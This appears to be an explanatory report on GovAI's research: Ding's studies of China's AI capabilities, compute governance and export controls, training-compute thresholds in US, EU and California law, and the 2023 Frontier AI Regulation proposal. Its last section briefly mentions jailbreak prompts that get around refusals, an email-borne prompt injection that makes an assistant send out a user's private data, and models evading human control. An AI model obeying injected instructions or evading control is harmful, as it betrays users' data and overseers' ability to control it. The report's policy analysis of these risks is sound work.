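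Use of GovAI's surveys by journalists and other researchers is easier to show than use by governments. GovAI's page for Zhang and Dafoe's report lists coverage in Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and the *MIT Technology Review*. Dreksler and her co-authors thanked Zhang, among others, for permission to reuse data or figures. Governments do not always follow public opinion on AI, even when they have good data on it. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a 2025 paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Gilbert and Zandermann found a gap between the British government's emphasis on AI's opportunities and public attitudes.

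## Early research on China's AI strategy and capabilities

Dafoe's research agenda had named China as an important actor that outsiders understood poorly. In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding, a GovAI researcher who reads Chinese, published a study of China's national AI plan and how close the country was to leading the field.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the plan in July 2017. It called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to produce more than 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) a year by 2020. One estimate put the market at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 output target meant about tenfold growth in three years.

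*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) disputed four common beliefs about China's AI strategy, including the belief that it began with the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017. The government had already added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects" in February 2017, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out.

Ding also found ministries competing for control, rather than the single top-down programme that people had imagined. An earlier plan had put four agencies in charge of the AI industry. The State Council's plan mentioned only one of them, the science ministry, which would house the office carrying out the plan. By the time the office opened, 15 government bodies had a part in it. Companies and city governments were also pursuing their own interests.

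A third belief was that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI. Ding cited a 2017 book that called for "strong regulations", written by researchers at the internet company Tencent and a government institute. His evidence here was thinner, as he partly acknowledged. Only one of the more than 150 people at a well-known 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked at a Chinese institution. He used an index to respond to the remaining belief, that China was winning an AI arms race.

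### The AI Potential Index

Ding divided a country's AI capacity into four "drivers": hardware, data, research and talent, and the commercial ecosystem. For each driver, he looked for figures that existed for both countries and turned them into shares of the world total. He averaged the shares within each driver, then averaged the four results. A country with a score of 100 would control all AI technology.

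| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing for makers of one kind of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and talent | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial ecosystem | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
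| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Ding concluded that China had about half the AI capability of the United States, but this result depends heavily on the choice of figures. The figures for the commercial driver were China's shares of the world's AI companies (23 per cent), investment from 2012 to 2016 (6.6 per cent) and start-up funding in 2017 (48 per cent). The last two both measure money going into AI companies, but they differ widely because Chinese funding rose so fast. Using only one of them changes the result a good deal, as does treating data differently. The percentages below come from unrounded scores.

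| Version of the index | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's own | 17 | 33 | 53% |
| Commercial driver based only on 2017 start-up funding | 23 | 32 | 71% |
| Commercial driver based only on 2012–2016 investment | 12 | 33 | 37% |
| Data left out | 16 | 42 | 39% |
| Data weighted five times as heavily as each other driver | 19 | 19 | 98% |

Ding tested the weights himself, because some people in the industry thought data would decide the contest. One of them was Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu. If *w* is the weight of data relative to each of the other drivers, the two countries are equal when

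20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

which gives a *w* of about 5.2. Ding's report has "over four times", which is correct but a little low. So the American lead survives any moderate change of weights, though its size does not. Ding called the index a first attempt and told readers to trust the relative sizes more than the exact numbers, but the relative sizes are what move most.

The measure of data is especially weak because it ignores what American companies collect from users abroad, a problem Ding mentioned in a note. The index also counts inputs and leaves out the quality of the AI systems each country built from them, so it could not show how many months or years behind Chinese systems were. Ding did notice a gap in chips, which later became the main constraint. Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in graphics processors, the best chips for training AI, but none of the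 ten largest Chinese chip-makers did.

### Chinese sources and the ChinAI newsletter

The study relied heavily on Ding's own translations. English-language reports, for example, had described the plan's targets as "market size", when the Chinese term means gross output, which includes sales from one industry to another. The book from Tencent and the government institute also gave him evidence of a real debate in China over data privacy, when foreigners often assumed Chinese companies could do as they liked with personal data.

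He did this regularly in a newsletter, *ChinAI*, which has run to more than 300 issues. In one issue, *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, he described the newsletter as "(sometimes) weekly translations of Chinese-language musings on AI and related topics".

In June 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. He cited American advantages in research quality and in the basic layers of the technology. A month later, in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) described him in *Fortune* as a dissenter from the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world.

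### Two judgements in 2023

By 2023 the contest was mainly about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In April of that year, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, including language models and systems that handled images, video or several kinds of data at once. Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, read the technical papers, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and applied for access to the few models that were open to the public.

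Ding and Xiao concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones, based on their size and their scores on English-language tests. Within about a year of OpenAI's GPT-3, Chinese developers had built models with more parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts in training. But Ding and Xiao noted that DeepMind had since shown that the amount of training data may matter as much as the number of parameters. On the English-language tests, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on one well-known benchmark.

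The study also found signs of strain. Alibaba stopped training one model after 35 of a planned 120 days. Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without chips from the American company Nvidia. WuDao 2.0, which the press had celebrated as ten times the size of GPT-3, was a collection of separate models. Twelve of the 26 projects discussed ethical issues such as bias or misuse in their papers or announcements, a finding that extended Ding's 2018 argument on ethics.

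Ding and Xiao reached a much harsher verdict a few weeks later in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Helen Toner, who was then on GovAI's advisory board and worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote that China was "years, not months" behind in language models, and cited Chinese researchers who put the lag at at least two or three years (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). The change in tone may partly reflect the evidence available, since the April study examined models released up to 2022 and the article also considered Baidu's disappointing answer to ChatGPT.

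The article was about American regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned the Senate that rules could slow American companies and let China or someone else move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was too far behind to benefit from an American slowdown. They added that Chinese developers copied so much foreign research that they would slow down when the leading foreign developers did, like a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream.

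They also argued that Chinese developers already faced much stricter political and regulatory limits than American ones. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data. In an interview for Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding was more relaxed about the draft and expected the government to soften it, which it did that summer.

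### DeepSeek and the lag since 2025

Chinese developers took at most 21 months to match GPT-4, the best American model at the time of the *Foreign Affairs* article, which is less than the article's estimate of two or three years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored 94.1 on an average of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis. GPT-4's stronger successor, GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, scored 95.5.

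In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Lawfare reported that R1 cost users 27 times less than o1. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.5 million. That figure excludes the data centre and staff.

R1 was also evidence against the argument that censorship would hold back Chinese AI. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, the Stanford scholar Xu Chenggang had predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT. Chinese models still avoid political subjects, but this has mattered little to people who want help with code or documents.

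By most measures, Chinese AI models were months behind American ones in 2026. These measures often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The comparison is a fair guide to the gap between the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. However, public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data.

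The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model reached the level of an earlier closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed in November. Alibaba said it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but the company did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported.

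Some headlines give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent for June, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. A gap of a few points on a benchmark can hide a large difference on difficult tasks. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, judged China roughly level with the US in ordinary Chinese conversation and in small models, but expected it to need another one or two years to catch up on long programming tasks that a model carries out on its own.

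These figures weaken the 2023 case for regulation. If a new law delayed American developers by six months, they would keep three-quarters of a two-year lead, but they would fall behind if their lead were only four months, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. The slipstream argument now matters most, but it is hard to test while American companies keep advancing. Chinese developers have come close to the leaders several times without taking a clear overall lead. This could be because they depend on the leaders, or because they have fewer good chips.

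### Critics and replies

In January 2025 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?* that three papers from two Chinese companies, one of them DeepSeek, had "annihilated any pretence that the US was decisively ahead". He was attacking a general complacency. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accused the AI safety community of consistently underrating China and never admitting it. Its examples did not include Ding, Toner or Xiao, but the charge fits their 2023 article. Some replied that China was following quickly, as they had expected, and still lacked computing power.

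Toner's response to DeepSeek was similar. According to Windows Central, she maintained that China was not in the lead and warned that lifting American controls on chip exports would hand it a huge victory. She may well be right, but saying that China is not ahead is a much weaker claim than saying that it is years behind.

The misjudgement was common. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had argued against the authors' view of regulation, but in May 2024 he too put the American lead at two to three years. By November he had admitted that new Chinese models had shocked him, according to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*. Ding's earlier scepticism has held up better. In 2018 and 2019 he was responding to people who thought China was about to take the lead, which it has not done.

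### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Ding's later work gives a different reason to doubt that China will come out ahead, which does not depend on whose models are best. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguished a country's capacity to innovate, or produce advances new to the world, from its capacity for diffusion, or spreading them through many kinds of work. He argued that diffusion matters more for a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI, because most of the productivity gain comes when ordinary firms reorganise around it, which can take decades.

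In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that although Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, the United States became the leading industrial economy partly because it had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machine tools to use. He thought China was weak in this respect, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. When he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, he cited his research with Dafoe on general-purpose technologies.

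Other analysts now see diffusion as China's strength. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that China has a plan to spread AI through industry, backed by incentives and penalties, while the United States has no such plan. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. But these numbers don't show how far AI has spread through China's economy, because chatting with Doubao adds little to productivity and a Qwen download in Brazil or Germany helps the economy there. Testing Ding's thesis would require figures on how many Chinese factories, hospitals and offices have changed the way they work.

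In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and work well, The Record reported. The chairs called this a security risk. By Ding's measure, it also benefits the United States, because American companies can use technology that Chinese companies paid to develop. Chinese officials may see it the same way. They have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, another developer, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to the Hudson Institute.

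## Computing power as a means of governing AI

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American ones, partly because the United States restricts sales to them. It can do this because the chips are physical goods that very few companies know how to make. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that, for the same reasons, governments can govern computing power more easily than any other input to AI. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI.

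### The case for compute

Developers train a model with data, algorithms and compute. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues thought compute was more like uranium, and gave four reasons why governments could control it.

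Large training runs are *detectable* because they take tens of thousands of chips, in buildings as big as several football fields that draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Chips are also *excludable*, because whoever has them can deny everyone else access, and *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count them and look up how fast they run. The *supply chain is concentrated*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's best AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

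None of this would help if developers needed little compute. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that the compute used for notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. It doubled about every six months, while the amount of computing a dollar bought took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from higher spending.

The paper lists ways to use compute for *visibility* (seeing what developers are doing), *allocation* (influencing who builds what) and *enforcement* (making people follow rules). Its authors disagreed about which of these policies, if any, would be desirable.

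An international chip registry would provide visibility. Makers and sellers would record each advanced chip and each change of owner, much as countries register cars. If a company's data centres held far fewer chips than the registry listed, that would suggest smuggling or a secret site. But the registry would not show what the chips were being used for, and satellite images can show a data centre but not the model training inside it.

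A government could allocate cheap computing time to projects it wants to encourage, such as medical research or AI safety. Governments already subsidise compute for academics, so this needs no new technology.

Rules could be enforced through the chips themselves. Under multiparty control, a cluster of chips would start a very large training run only after several parties had each approved it digitally. If two governments shared control, neither could start such a run alone. Multiparty control is much further from use than a subsidy, and Sastry and colleagues warned that some of their ideas still needed fundamental research.

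Sastry and colleagues also warned that the same tools could do harm. To check what a data centre is running, an inspector may have to look at customers' work, which can include personal data and trade secrets. Control over the largest computers would give a government or a few companies great power over everyone else. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and developing technology that lets inspectors verify a claim without seeing the data behind it. They would use compute controls only against dangers that justify acting before any harm occurs, with legal safeguards and periodic reviews of which hardware to control. Leaving out small users protects most people's privacy, but it doesn't limit the power of whoever controls the large machines.

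### Export controls

The United States was already using compute this way when the paper came out. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it applied to TSMC.

The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links. The department closed this gap a year after setting the limits, but by then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them and wrote software to make up for the slow links. This weakens the case for one enforcement idea in Sastry and colleagues' paper, which was to limit the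 connections between chips so that no one could assemble a huge cluster. Such a limit would have to be far stricter than the one the H800 met.

American policy has changed several times since. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Chinese-made chips do not seem to have made up for the shortage. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but it is consistent with the shortage continuing. Chinese models are only months behind, so America's large advantage in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models.

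### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Export controls can stop a customer from buying chips, but the customer may still be able to rent them. Many developers rent their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim of GovAI and colleagues proposed that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. A cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of large users, verify what developers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules.

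A cloud provider could do much of the verifying without reading a customer's code. Its billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the training compute. If a developer reports 10²⁵ FLOP after renting enough chips for 10²⁶, a regulator can ask what the rest was used for. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed experiments or chips that were serving users.

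The scheme is less useful against a developer that builds its own data centre or splits its work between several cloud companies, none of which sees all of it. Google would also be reporting on itself, because it runs a cloud and develops frontier AI.

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Heim had already suggested that large cloud companies should have to identify their customers, as banks do. That month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The department published its proposal in January 2024.

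### Compute thresholds

The order also required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at GovAI, explained what such a compute threshold can do.

They argued that it should serve only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards those models need should then depend on tests of what they can do. Similarly, EU law requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, but the number of users does not determine how dangerous a platform is.

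Regulators can use compute to identify models that need scrutiny before training starts, because developers plan it carefully in advance. A model's capabilities are closer to the danger, but nobody can test them until the model exists. Compute is also a single number that outsiders can check, and a developer that cuts it without improving its methods gets a worse model. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run and assuming a low rental price.

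Compute is only indirectly related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's *loss*, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Another GovAI paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), concluded that compute thresholds should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risk is acceptable.

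| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model becomes a "controlled model" under export rules | Dropped in May 2025 |
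| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a "frontier model" | In force |

The EU's threshold is the more flexible of the two still in force. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users. Heim and Koessler thought the EU threshold was meant to cover models at the frontier, and the threshold in the US order was meant to cover models beyond it. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but outside estimates put several models above 10²⁵, including GPT-4.

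SB 53 also takes revenue into account. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Michigan bill would use spending instead of compute, covering any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

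### Working out a model's training compute

The standard estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, therefore takes

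6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ without adding parameters.

A cloud company can check the result from its own records. If the developer rented 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about 65 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

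Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, though the model scored almost as well as GPT-4o.

The formula covers only *pre-training*, the large first run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers). Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore this later training because it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and because companies would otherwise have to recalculate for every new version. But a recital in the EU Act counts all computation meant to improve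 a model before its release. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

The lawmakers' choice looks better now that developers rely much more on reinforcement learning. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much this training can add to a model's capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pre-training but scored 137 to o3's 149. A regulator who looked only at pre-training would have missed these differences.

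### Objections to thresholds

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since newer small models often outperform older large ones. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the US threshold, so in her view the order addressed imagined future systems and neglected the harms of existing ones.

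Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant challenges but had misdescribed the laws, which use compute mainly to trigger reports and tests. They already agreed with her that compute is a poor measure of danger. But her criticism also applies to using compute to select which models to test. If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, later tests can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The argument therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold.

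That number grows as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months:

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

Heim and Koessler had anticipated this and recommended regular updates. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. Reasons to raise it include tests showing that models of a certain size are safe, and cheaper computing that brings many small companies over the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and California reviews its definitions every year.

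Developers can stay below a compute threshold more quickly through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU recital partly deals with this by counting the computation a developer uses to generate training data. It is less clear how to treat cases where one company distils another's model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models directly if they cost more than $5 million to make. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examined other ways to gain ability without much new training compute, such as reusing an existing model. It still defended thresholds because they make it easy to spot potentially dangerous models in advance.

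Compute spent at run time is harder to accommodate. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models usually do better with more compute for each question. A model's ability can therefore differ considerably between users, even though its training compute is fixed. Toby Ord, a long-serving member of GovAI's board, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could derail governance by training thresholds. He thought the effects were less certain if developers instead used the extra run-time compute to train better models.

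Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pre-training to be worth no more than a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and did not expect them to let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's 10²⁵, so even by their estimate, an improved model trained at the EU's threshold could match an unimproved one trained at California's. Run-time compute remains visible, though, because running a model at great length for many users still takes a lot of chips, which a cloud company can count.

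Other researchers had the opposite worry, that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper partly from GovAI, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They expected a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

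### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so these forecasts rest largely on outside estimates. Anthropic gave a rare indication of its own figures in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, so forecasts of the number of models above each threshold may be too high as well.

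The threshold in California's SB 53 is the most affected. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that Anthropic's compute figures include reinforcement learning, as the law's measure does. Most of the year's Claude models therefore do not count as frontier models under the law, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The rescinded US order used the same number and would not have covered those models either.

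The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ works better. Kaplan wrote that many models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ but gave no minimum, so some could be below 10²⁵ as well. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁵ would probably cover more Claude models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That suggests several are between the two thresholds. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

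McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Others suspect that the burden would fall on smaller companies. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, attacked a draft federal bill that used the 10²⁵ threshold, which he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern is reasonable if the threshold is based on compute alone, since Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of that size cost only about $7 million. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties. It would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, as would any similar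 exemption.

California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

On LessWrong, backslashN thought the disclosure was very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might now be enough to build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He reasoned that if Claude Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training methods had since become about three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. On those assumptions, monitoring might still catch the first model to reach a new level of ability, but it would be less and less likely to catch later models at that level.

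Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some newer proposals would therefore track all of a company's compute instead of one training run. Anthropic now publishes its own breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every use of their chips and publish the totals. In their example, a company that has agreed to slow down cuts the share of compute it spends on making models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They considered the basic version too easy to cheat, but thought stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The scheme would provide the visibility that Sastry and colleagues wanted without depending on a fixed number of FLOP, though auditors would need to see far more of a company's private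 work.

### GovAI's influence on the legal thresholds

GovAI's best-known papers on compute came too late to shape the first compute thresholds. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, and Heim and Koessler followed in May. Heim and Koessler were partly explaining and defending existing rules, and they judged both the order and the Act to be mostly in line with their advice.

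But GovAI had published on the idea earlier. Heim and Koessler listed only a few works that discussed compute as a point of control and suggested thresholds, including a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation led by GovAI's Markus Anderljung, and Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud companies. Officials could have drawn on the Anderljung paper, which appeared more than three months before the order. Egan and Heim's proposal came out only days before the order, so the published version had little time to influence it.

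Officials also had sources other than GovAI. Sastry and colleagues credited Tim Hwang with being among the first to highlight the role of compute, in 2018. They took their division of AI into data, algorithms and compute from a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan of CSET, who was advising the White House on AI when Biden signed the order. Buchanan's position was a more direct route into the order than any known from GovAI.

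SB 53 came after all of these papers, and one part of it resembles GovAI's work. The California Department of Technology says its review under the law must consider whether developers can tell early on if they are covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler had named the same three advantages of compute. But these are also ordinary qualities of a workable rule, and the bill uses the 10²⁶ figure already familiar from Biden's order. It also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that figure, which Heim and Koessler had advised against. Without a citation or an account from someone who drafted the bill, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

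## The 2023 proposal to regulate frontier AI and the laws that followed

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the law must also specify their duties. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a set of duties when neither the United States nor the European Union had a law on frontier models.

The paper had 24 authors. Four listed GovAI as an affiliation, four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. Another had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI, and the rest came from universities, think tanks, other non-profits and a law firm. The authors included Cullen O'Keefe, who had developed the windfall clause at GovAI and was by then at OpenAI, and Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds a year later. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

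*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* defined frontier AI as highly capable *foundation models* (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Examples were enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, or evading human control. Its authors did not think any model then in use had reached this level, but thought the next generation might. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier as the most advanced models, because a regulator can't easily judge a model's dangers before deciding whether the law covers it.

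### Why rules on use might not be enough

The paper's first premise is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, had appeared suddenly in larger models. Nobody can test for every skill, and users discover new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it. The paper acknowledged that some researchers dispute whether the sudden jumps are real. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, though, because testers can also miss an ability that grew slowly if they never look for it.

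Known dangers are hard to contain too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send out the user's private data. Some harmful requests look harmless, because the same persuasive writing can be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

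Frontier models can also spread beyond their developers. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost very little, so far more people could misuse one than build one. They might get one if its developer released it openly, a rival reproduced it or someone stole it. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although the imitation probably fell short of the original.

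Most AI rules at the time covered particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but would miss some of the worst risks, because criminals can misuse a model outside any regulated sector and nobody can recall a model that has leaked. They concluded that regulation had to apply to developers before they released a model, and perhaps before they trained it.

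### Standards, reporting and licences

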